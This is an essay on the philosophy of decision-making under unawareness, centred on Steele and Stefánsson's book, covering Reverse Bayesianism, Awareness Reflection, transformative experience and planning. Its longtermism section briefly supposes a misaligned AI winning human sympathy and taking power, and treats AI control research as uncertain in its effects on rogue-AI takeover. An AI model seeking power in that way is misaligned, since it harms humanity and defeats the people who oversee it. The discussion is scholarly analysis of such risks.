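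Karni and Vierø, who proposed Reverse Bayesianism, have a way to separate the probability of a discovery from its utility. *Awareness of Unawareness* (2014, final version 2017) adds an abstract consequence, "none of the above", to the known results of each action. They use bets with familiar prizes to measure how likely an agent thinks a discovery is, and acts that promise to deliver whatever she discovers, if anything, to measure its utility. They do not let her compare acts that would pay out an unknown consequence in a fully described state, because nobody could settle such a bet.

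Steele and Stefánsson describe a patient choosing between an old drug and a newly approved one that did better in trials. She would rather bet on the new drug's success than on the old one's, yet she takes the old one. Her choice would make no sense if success and failure were the only results she considered possible, but it makes sense if she is worried about side effects that nobody has identified.

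These methods need a fixed point for comparison, and sometimes there is none. The policy-maker may suspect that every event on her list, including smog, will split according to some property that has never occurred to her. Her preferences given the known events then already reflect her hopes and fears about the unknown, so comparing them with her overall preferences cannot isolate those attitudes. If she expects only some events to split, the method still works on a smaller scale. She can compare her preference given smog with her preference given "smog, but otherwise things as they are". The difference reflects her attitude to the kinds of smog she cannot describe.

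### Where the numbers come from

Even if choices reveal the numbers, an agent who is still deciding needs a basis for them. Steele and Stefánsson say that she should proceed much as she does with any abstract proposition. Someone deciding whether to cycle to work may consider "some unusual road incident" without separately considering collisions and swooping magpies. The cyclist omits details because they don't matter, whereas the policy-maker omits them because she can't supply them, but Steele and Stefánsson think this difference is minor. The policy-maker can still observe that the unforeseen effects of major new technologies have tended to disrupt natural and social systems, and set the utility of "??" accordingly.

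The comparison is more convincing for utility than for probability. Cyclists know roughly how often something unusual happens on the road. For a rate of surprises, one would need a rule like the one that Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, derives from assumptions about an agent's choices. After T observations, of which n were of a kind never seen before, the probability that the next will also be new is

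(αn + θ) / (T + θ)

where θ reflects how strongly she expected novelty at the outset and α how far past novelties raise her expectation of more. Suppose she has a record of 20 side effects, of 4 different kinds, and sets θ at 1. If α is 0.5, the probability of a new kind is 3/21, or about 0.14. If α is 0, it is 1/21, or about 0.05. With the −100 from the table, deployment breaks even at about 0.09, so the same record supports abstaining on one setting and deploying on the other. The rule also assumes that each observation comes about in much the same way as the last, which is doubtful for an intervention without precedent.

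Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, argues that anyone who includes a catch-all should leave open both its credence and how probable it would make any given evidence. That seems honest, but if the credence could be anything from 0.05 to 0.2, the expected utility of deploying ranges from 4.5 to −12, and the table no longer settles what to do. Steele and Stefánsson allow that the estimates may be rough or imprecise, but they do not say how to choose when some estimates in the range favour deploying and others don't.

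Karni and Vierø suggest that the utility of "none of the above" reflects the fear or excitement that the unknown evokes. Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, call such a move "a far last resort", because it reduces the catch-all to something like surprise at one's own attitudes. This is a little unfair to the drug example, in which the patient fears for her health and not just being surprised. The models differ more clearly. Karni and Vierø give the unknown consequence a single utility, whichever action produces it, although some actions may be more likely to produce it than others. In the book's table, "??" can be terrible if the decision-maker deploys and mild if she abstains, which suits the climate case better.

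Karni and Vierø say more about what happens after a discovery. Their theory allows an agent's credence that something is still missing to fall, rise or stay the same. It might fall after the discovery of a new region of the Earth, which left less to explore, and rise after the discovery of atoms, which suggested that people knew less than they had thought.

Grant and Quiggin doubt that an agent can calculate the expected benefit of guarding against the unknown. On her own model, a rule of caution can only make her worse off, since it sometimes forbids the option that looks best. They propose that she adopt such rules anyway when she has inductive grounds for thinking that the model is incomplete. If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of known risks will be biased towards poorly understood options, and the precautionary principle offsets the bias. Under their strong version of the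 principle, she must avoid any course open to unfavourable surprises. They concede that this can be too conservative, and offer a modified version that permits such a course if it includes a fallback that limits the damage. By that standard, a cooling scheme that its operators could quickly halt would be easier to defend than one they could not.

The two approaches often recommend the same thing. Steele and Stefánsson object mainly to the pessimism of the rule, which they compare to Murphy's law, and they suggest drawing on narrower classes of past decisions. Surprises after a change of career, for instance, may be moderately good or moderately bad. This advice is sensible when there are many similar past decisions. For solar radiation management there are few, and the result will depend heavily on whether one compares it to volcanic eruptions or to the history of industrial technology.

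### Deferring to a more aware self

An agent who expects to learn what is in the catch-all can also consider what she will believe once she has learned it. In the book's example, someone is deciding whether to go to the beach or stay at home. She has thought of sunny and cloudy weather and gives each a credence of 0.4. She suspects that she has overlooked another kind of weather (in fact, mist), and gives the catch-all, written "??", the remaining 0.2. If she expected to be less confident of sunshine once she had thought of the missing kind, it would be odd for her not to be less confident already, because her later self will know everything she knows now and will have a better view of the possibilities.

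Steele and Stefánsson turn this thought into a principle, *Awareness Reflection*, modelled on one that Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984 for ordinary learning. Let P be her present credences and P+ a set of credences that she might have later. Let Q be the proposition that she will in fact have those later credences, and that nothing will have changed except her awareness. Then for any proposition A that she can already entertain,

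P(A | Q) = P+(A)

Suppose she can list all the credences that she might come to have, P₁+ to Pₙ+, with corresponding propositions Q₁ to Qₙ. If she is sure that exactly one of these propositions is true, her credence in A is the average of her credences in A given each of them, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. Substituting the principle into that average gives the expectational form:

P(A) = P(Q₁) × P₁+(A) + … + P(Qₙ) × Pₙ+(A)

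An agent's present credence should equal the credence she expects, on average, to have. The derivation also works in reverse, provided she will always be certain of her own credences.

The principle allows her to predict large changes. Suppose she thinks that these later states are equally likely and that there are no others:

| | Now | Later state 1 | Later state 2 | Expected later credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
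| Sunny | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Clouded | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| ?? | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Her expected credences match her present ones, so she satisfies Awareness Reflection. But she now finds sunshine and cloud equally likely, and she is certain that she will later think one of them three times as likely as the other. Reverse Bayesianism would keep the ratio at 1 to 1, so she predicts that she will violate it. Someone who plans to keep all her old ratios satisfies Awareness Reflection automatically, because the growth she anticipates only splits "??" and leaves her other credences unchanged.

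The difference can affect what she does. If only her average later credence matters to her, she will choose as if she expected no change. If she dislikes uncertainty about her future opinions, she may stay at home because she fears arriving at the beach just as she becomes convinced that it will be cloudy.

Pettigrew's weighted-average requirement is weaker than Awareness Reflection because it allows any set of weights, whereas Awareness Reflection requires the weights to be the agent's own credences about which later state she will be in. But Awareness Reflection still constrains her predictions only in relation to her present credences. If she has no independent idea of how her opinions will change, she can satisfy it by predicting any future credences that average out to her present ones. Steele and Stefánsson acknowledge that one can read the principle as merely describing how a rational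 agent arrives at her credences, but they still regard it as a substantive norm.

### Four bets and a sure loss

Their formal argument is a *Dutch book*, a package of individually acceptable bets that guarantees a loss. Let A be sunshine. Suppose her credence in A, given Q, is 0.6, although Q says that her later credence in A will be 0.4. Her credence in Q is 0.5. A bookmaker first sells her three bets at prices that she considers fair:

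- Bet 1 costs 0.30 and pays 1 if A and Q are both true.
- Bet 2 costs 0.30 and pays 0.60 if Q is false.
- Bet 3 costs 0.10 and pays 0.20 if Q is true.

If Q turns out to be true, she now has a credence of 0.4 in sunshine. The bookmaker then pays her 0.40 for Bet 4, in which she must pay out 1 if A is true. She considers that price fair too. Her gains and losses are:

| | Q false | Q true, sunny | Q true, not sunny |
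|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | −0.30 | 0.70 | −0.30 |
| Bet 2 | 0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Bet 3 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Bet 4 | not offered | −0.60 | 0.40 |
| Total | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

She loses 0.10 whatever happens. In effect, she buys a bet on sunshine while she values it highly and sells it back for less after her credence in sunshine has fallen. The other bets ensure that she loses the same amount if her credence does not fall. If her present conditional credence were too low instead of too high, the bookmaker could reverse the bets.

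The argument works only if she can formulate Q and has a credence in sunshine given Q. If she has never considered what her later credences might be, the bookmaker has no prices to exploit. Steele and Stefánsson therefore also offer a weaker version of the principle, which rules out a mismatch without requiring her to have a conditional credence. To apply the expectational form, she must be able to list all her possible later credences. They argue that she can do this without being able to say what she will become aware of, because she needs to predict only how her credences in *familiar* propositions will move. A beach-goer might manage that for sunshine, but it is much harder to imagine a policy-maker listing every opinion she might hold about the climate after a decade of solar radiation management.

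The other condition is that only her awareness changes. This excludes what they call epistemic interference, such as mind-altering drugs or an arts festival so overwhelming that it changes her whole belief system, for neither better nor worse. In those cases she need not defer to her future self. But it is often unclear whether the condition holds, since new possibilities usually come with new evidence. A misty morning, for example, both brings the possibility of mist to mind and is evidence of it. On their own account, she also cannot tell from the size or direction of a change in credence whether awareness alone produced it. Awareness Reflection therefore seems sound as a standard for an idealized case, but few real decisions will meet its conditions exactly.

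### Paying to bind oneself

A companion principle, *Preference Awareness Reflection*, applies the same idea to choices. If an agent predicts that only her awareness will grow, she should not predict that her ranking of two actions will change. Suppose she prefers going to the beach, but expects to prefer staying at home once she thinks of the kind of weather she is missing. She should then change her mind now. She may still think it possible that her ranking will change, because the principle concerns only how she expects to value the actions later.

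Steele and Stefánsson say that the usual kind of Dutch book is not available here, so they argue from what the agent would pay to limit her own options. Suppose she values going to the beach 1 unit more today than staying at home, but is sure she will change her mind and stay unless that option is removed. She should then be willing to pay up to 1 unit to remove it. She would be paying to stop her better-informed future self from acting on what she had learned.

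People do sometimes bind themselves for good reasons. A father who remembers the sleepless nights with a toddler may have a vasectomy because he expects to be tempted later to have another child. Steele and Stefánsson reply that he knows more now, or at least remembers more vividly, than he will when the temptation comes. He may also expect age to change him fundamentally. Neither reason applies to the beach-goer, since by assumption her later self differs only in being more aware.

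This does distinguish the cases, but the argument about payment then adds little. The father's willingness to pay is no sign of irrationality, so the same willingness cannot by itself show that the beach-goer is irrational. Her fault is that she refuses to defer to someone better placed to judge the same question, which was already the informal reason for Awareness Reflection.

If the principle is right, the policy-maker who favours deployment in every known event cannot justify her decision to abstain by saying that she expects to like deployment less once she is more aware, while valuing it as highly as ever today. Her present valuation must already include the bad prospects, which the model records in the catch-all.

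### Becoming a parent

The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that this sort of planning is impossible for some choices. In *Transformative Experience* (2014) and related work, Paul considers people who care what it will be like for them to have a child. They cannot know until they have one, and Paul doubts that even other people's testimony could tell them. They are like Mary in Frank Jackson's thought experiment. She has learned all about colour in a black-and-white room but has never seen any. Paul concludes that they cannot choose rationally in the standard way, by assigning values to the outcomes, though they might choose based on how much they value the discovery itself.

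Steele and Stefánsson grant that for some people the experience matters and is inaccessible beforehand. They propose treating the change as awareness growth. This may be an expansion, as when a new parent discovers a previously unimagined kind of tiredness in which one still functions reasonably well. Or it may be a refinement, as when the parent realises that the child's sociability affects how pleasant it is to spend time with other people. They think that ordinary uncertainty about which outcome will occur and an inability to give precise probabilities are both too common to explain what is special about Paul's cases. They find it more plausible that the prospective parent does not know what the possible experiences are.

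On this reading, the table for parenthood has a "??" column, like the one for solar radiation management, and a version of Awareness Reflection for values applies to it. On the assumption that growing awareness will lead her to value an outcome at a certain level, someone should value it at that level now. Suppose there is a part of parenthood she cannot yet describe, and she thinks there is a 0.7 chance that she will come to value it at 20 and a 0.3 chance that she will come to value it at −10. If she expects her probabilities for the events to stay fixed and does not mind which values she ends up with, its present value to her is 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × (−10) = 11. She estimates such figures by asking how someone just like her, but more aware, would judge the outcome. She can draw on the experience of people like her who have had children, and on how earlier surprises in her own life turned out.

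Parenthood may also change what she fundamentally cares about. Steele and Stefánsson answer that she should defer only to future selves she regards as more enlightened, and set aside any who would simply be different people. They admit that this principle "may rarely be applicable", since it requires her to have considered the values she might come to hold.

Steele and Stefánsson's reply shows that an unknown experience does not by itself make expected value meaningless. Paul can accept that and still ask what justifies the 0.7. If testimony conveys as little as Paul believes, watching other parents will not justify it, and someone who has never had a child may be poorly placed to say which of her future selves would be enlightened and which merely changed. Steele and Stefánsson have the stronger case on testimony, since parents describe regret and delight in terms that childless people can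 partly understand, and a rough estimate is enough for many decisions. The objection about future selves is harder to answer, because a prospective parent has to judge the change by the values she holds before it happens.

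## Where the book has been used, from planning to AI

The policy-maker and the prospective parent both had to put a value on something they could not describe. Professional planners usually start by trying to reduce what is unknown, using methods they have developed for this. Steele and Stefánsson regard these methods as complementary to their more abstract theory.

### Planning so that surprises matter less

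Scenario planners look for the few factors that most affect how their options turn out, and build scenarios from extreme values of those factors. For decisions about cutting greenhouse gas emissions, two such factors are population growth and technological change. If each can be fast or slow, there are four scenarios, which mark the corners of the space the planners have to consider. They hope the future will fall somewhere between the corners, even if they cannot describe it in detail.

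When the important factors are hard to pick out by eye, planners with a detailed predictive model can run it under widely varying assumptions and have a computer sort the results, perhaps millions of them, into a manageable number of clusters. This is called computer-assisted scenario discovery. It can increase awareness on the book's broad definition, because planners can't factor in a possibility they never notice among the results. But the computer can vary only what the model's builders put in. If the conservationist's model had no variable for native plants, she could run it a million times without learning that the moth might become a pest.

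Steele and Stefánsson interpret these methods as attempts to make any further growth in awareness harmless. Later discoveries would only split scenarios already on the list, without favouring one over another, so the planners could keep their relative credences as Reverse Bayesianism requires. Steele and Stefánsson deny that rationality demands this in general, but they think a decision-maker may reasonably aspire to a position in which Reverse Bayesianism holds.

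Stable credences are not enough, however. Suppose that a policy is worth 10 if emissions turn out high and −5 if they turn out low, and that doing nothing is worth 0. The planners then discover a factor that splits the high-emissions scenario into two equally likely versions. With illustrative numbers:

| | High emissions (credence 0.6) | Low emissions (credence 0.4) | Expected utility of the policy |
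|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 10 | −5 | 4 |
| The two versions are worth 14 and 6 | 10 on average | −5 | 4 |
| The two versions are worth 14 and −10 | 2 on average | −5 | −0.8 |

The credences stay at 3 to 2 throughout, but in the last row the policy has become worse than doing nothing. Steele and Stefánsson therefore add that, ideally, the values of the coarse outcomes should also stay the same after the discovery.

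On this interpretation, a planning exercise fails if a discovery of the expected sort changes the relative merits of the options much more than the planners predicted, as in the last row. It also fails if their awareness grows in a way they had not anticipated, for instance because something happens that fits none of their scenarios. It does not fail merely because a scenario they thought unlikely comes true. Planners can usually recognise a failure only afterwards, and a few years without surprises are weak evidence of success, since a gap in their list of scenarios may take longer to show.

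Steele and Stefánsson acknowledge that planners would probably describe their aim more simply, as finding all the options and evaluating them well. Some of the planning methods do not use probabilities or expected utility. A planner using one of these has no credence ratios to preserve, but can still ask whether a surprise changed which option looked best.

### Does the argument reach the far future?

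Eichberger reviewed the book in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in 2022, and the *Journal of Economic Methodology* published a review in 2024. Unawareness, the book's subject, has also come up in a debate about longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future are of particular moral importance. Joe Roussos raised unawareness as a problem for longtermists in 2021. The fullest statement of the problem, a series of online posts, cites the book as one formal model of unawareness but uses a different model and reaches a more sceptical conclusion.

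The central argument comes from DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*. It addresses people who want to do as much good as possible for everyone, however distant in space or time, and it goes roughly as follows:

1. An altruist lists the hypotheses about the future that she is aware of, and adds a catch-all for every possible world they leave out.
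2. Her hypotheses are coarse. "Misaligned superintelligent AI takes over" covers futures in which the AI leaves humans nothing and futures in which it leaves them 1% of the reachable universe.
3. Her evidence does not settle how likely these finer possibilities are, so she represents her opinion by a set of probability distributions instead of one. One distribution might give the two futures 0.8 and 0.2, and another 0.2 and 0.8.
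4. She works out the expected value of each strategy under every distribution. One strategy is better than another only if it does better under all of them.
5. For the strategies she is considering, the distributions disagree. She therefore has no reason, as far as the impartial good is concerned, to choose one over another.

Coarse hypotheses and an unspecified remainder are also the two places where the book's policy-maker allowed for her ignorance. She could still rank her options because she had put numbers on both. Suppose that, in the futures an altruist can describe, acting is better than not acting by 10 units. If her credence in the catch-all is c, and acting is better by v units there (or worse, if v is negative), the expected advantage of acting is

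(1 − c) × 10 + c × v

This is positive only if v is greater than −10(1 − c)/c.

| Credence in the catch-all | Acting is better only if v is above |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | −90 |
| 0.5 | −10 |
| 0.9 | about −1.1 |

Expected utility can still rank her options if she can put limits on v, but the larger the catch-all, the tighter those limits must be. If the catch-all is small, she only has to be confident that the unknown does not hold something terrible, but if it is large, she has to know fairly exactly how the unknown possibilities balance out. If she can put no limits on v, even a small catch-all prevents a ranking.

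DiGiovanni argues that very little can be said about v, because the possibilities people think of are not a fair sample of those they miss. Interests and chance conversations affect what comes to mind. A bias towards action may bring up reasons to intervene, while an aversion to risk may bring up reasons not to. Suppose that someone who campaigns for the welfare of digital minds realises that the campaign could help a misaligned AI to win human sympathy and take power. To work out whether this should make her more pessimistic about all the possibilities still undiscovered, and by how much, a proper Bayesian would need to know how likely she was to have this thought given each way those possibilities might be, and nobody has such figures.

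DiGiovanni's worked example is AI control, meaning safeguards intended to keep an AI system from doing harm even if it is misaligned. In the example, work on control might lower the probability that a rogue AI imposes its values and colonizes space by 2 percentage points, or raise it by 1. It might raise the probability that benevolent humans do so by 1 point, or lower it by half a point. Some combinations of these estimates make the work beneficial, and others make it harmful. The figures are invented, which DiGiovanni says is the point, since nothing justifies narrower ranges. But ranges that include both gains and losses already assume much of the conclusion, so DiGiovanni's case depends on the arguments about biased sampling and coarse hypotheses.

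Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, two of the best-known defenders of longtermism, accept some imprecision but think it does little damage. In a passage that DiGiovanni quotes, they doubt that any reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which efforts to reduce AI risk save only 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni answers that this underestimates how such efforts could backfire. Control research might make AI companies complacent, or raise the risk of extinction from another cause, such as a great-power war. These worries are reasonable, but listing possible harms doesn't show that they are comparable in size to the intended benefit.

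### What the book can say in reply

Steele and Stefánsson would presumably advise the altruist to estimate v from how earlier surprises turned out. That was already difficult for solar radiation management, and it is much harder here because nobody has seen how any intervention turned out after a million years. People have seen the unforeseen effects of new technologies only over decades or centuries, and those surprises may not resemble the ones that matter most to her.

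Another reply concerns step 3. Steele and Stefánsson have some sympathy with imprecise credences, but they would find it "very surprising indeed" if growing awareness made such credences compulsory. DiGiovanni's argument depends on something close to that requirement. If the altruist's credence in the catch-all is 0.5 and she settles on −5 for v, the expected advantage of acting is 2.5, and she has broken none of the book's rules.

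The altruist breaks no rule by using −5, but she would have broken none with −15 either, and then the expected advantage of acting would be −2.5. Steele and Stefánsson deliberately set aside what is wrong with someone who has coherent credences but is almost certain that the moon is made of green cheese. They leave open whether such a person violates any norm beyond the laws of probability. DiGiovanni similarly complains that the altruist has no better reason for −5 than for −15. Expected utility does rank her options, but the ranking is only as good as her guess. Experience can support the guess in a decision about a career or a new drug, but for the very long run, DiGiovanni's complaint seems to me justified.

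The book's other resource is investigation, along with the option to postpone a decision until more is known. Steele and Stefánsson report two relevant results from economics. Evan Piermont showed that an observer can identify people who expect to become more aware by their willingness to pay to postpone a choice, even when every plan they can think of is already available. John Quiggin proved, within his own framework, that becoming more aware is worth more to agents who are more risk-averse.

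*The Learning Trap*, a reply to DiGiovanni's series, tests the value of investigation with simulated agents. One agent keeps to the status quo whenever its options are incomparable. It never acted in 300 runs because its estimates were too imprecise, and they stayed imprecise because it never acted. Another agent had the same imprecise estimates but picked freely among incomparable options, and it did as well as an agent with precise probabilities. Across a wide range of probabilities, exploring first and adapting later did better than abstaining, provided that acting revealed how things worked and there was enough time to benefit. In single decisions without feedback, though, precise best guesses did no better than coin flips, as one would expect from DiGiovanni's argument.

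Decisions about the far future have features of both settings. People could learn from experience whether control research makes companies complacent, but they could not find out in time whether a universe colonized by humans would be better than one colonized by misaligned AIs. DiGiovanni separately requires that an intervention bring about the intended change without causing equally large harms elsewhere, and that the change itself be good. Exploration helps mainly with the first requirement.

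A competition essay, *a case for ignoring unawareness 1*, considers the argument that if DiGiovanni is right, we have no good reason to choose any action over any other, so we may as well assume DiGiovanni is wrong and carry on as before. The essay acknowledges DiGiovanni's answer that even if the impartial good gives no guidance, people can have other reasons for acting, such as compassion or a rule against dishonesty. Someone who ignores unawareness may then act against reasons that do apply, unless they care only about impartial consequences.

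### Idealized agents and AI

So far, AI has been something people make decisions about. The book's theory might also fit an artificial agent that makes decisions itself. Steele and Stefánsson have in mind agents ranging from private citizens to the global community, but their model requires only a set of propositions, credences and values, which a machine could have.

The book's agent is close to ideal except in her awareness. Her credences and choices are coherent, and she trusts her future self. When she plans, she assumes that she will keep reasoning well, learn only what is true, and revise her credences in ways she now considers rational. But Steele and Stefánsson don't assume that she starts with a complete list of possibilities. The usual ideal Bayesian agent has a model that already covers everything that could happen, so it only has to redistribute probability among those possibilities.

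A designer might try to avoid the problem by including placeholders from the beginning. Patrick Maher proposed this for science in 1995, using a variable proposition with a probability above zero for each theory that nobody had yet formulated. In 2010 Leah Henderson and colleagues arranged scientific theories in a fixed hierarchy that scientists fill in as they think of new theories. Steele and Stefánsson object that such models allow only the kinds of discovery they already have a slot for. An engineer might welcome that restriction because it makes the system's learning more predictable, but the system would still be unprepared for anything outside the hierarchy.

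According to the book's acknowledgements, the Humanising Machine Intelligence project at the Australian National University supported Steele's research, and Steele and Stefánsson presented related work to a reading group at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute in 2020. Neither link is evidence that anyone has used the theory to build an AI system.

The formal study of unawareness, to which the book contributes, began partly in computer science. Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern published *Belief, awareness, and limited reasoning* in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1987. In the standard logic of belief, an agent believes whatever is true in every world she considers possible, and therefore believes every logical truth, however complicated. Fagin and Halpern gave each agent a set of sentences that she is aware of. She *explicitly* believes a sentence only if it belongs to that set and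 is true in every world she considers possible. Researchers could then describe several agents who are aware of different things, as the players in a game might be. Steele and Stefánsson instead follow one agent as her awareness changes.

Halpern later worked on a problem closer to theirs, independently and well before the book. In *MDPs with Unawareness* (2010), Halpern, Nan Rong and Ashutosh Saxena adapted the Markov decision process, a standard AI model in which an agent collects rewards as its actions move it between states. Their agent may not know all the actions open to it, but it can explore to find new ones. They worked out when such an agent can learn to act almost as well as possible, and how quickly.

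The answer depends on how the chance of a discovery changes as the search goes on. Suppose one useful action remains undiscovered. If the chance of finding it on the nth attempt (given that all earlier attempts failed) is 1/(n + 1), an agent that keeps searching is certain to find it eventually. If the chance is 1/(n + 1)², there is a probability of 1/2 that the agent never finds it, however long it searches. An agent that has searched for a long time without success may be unable to tell which case it is in.
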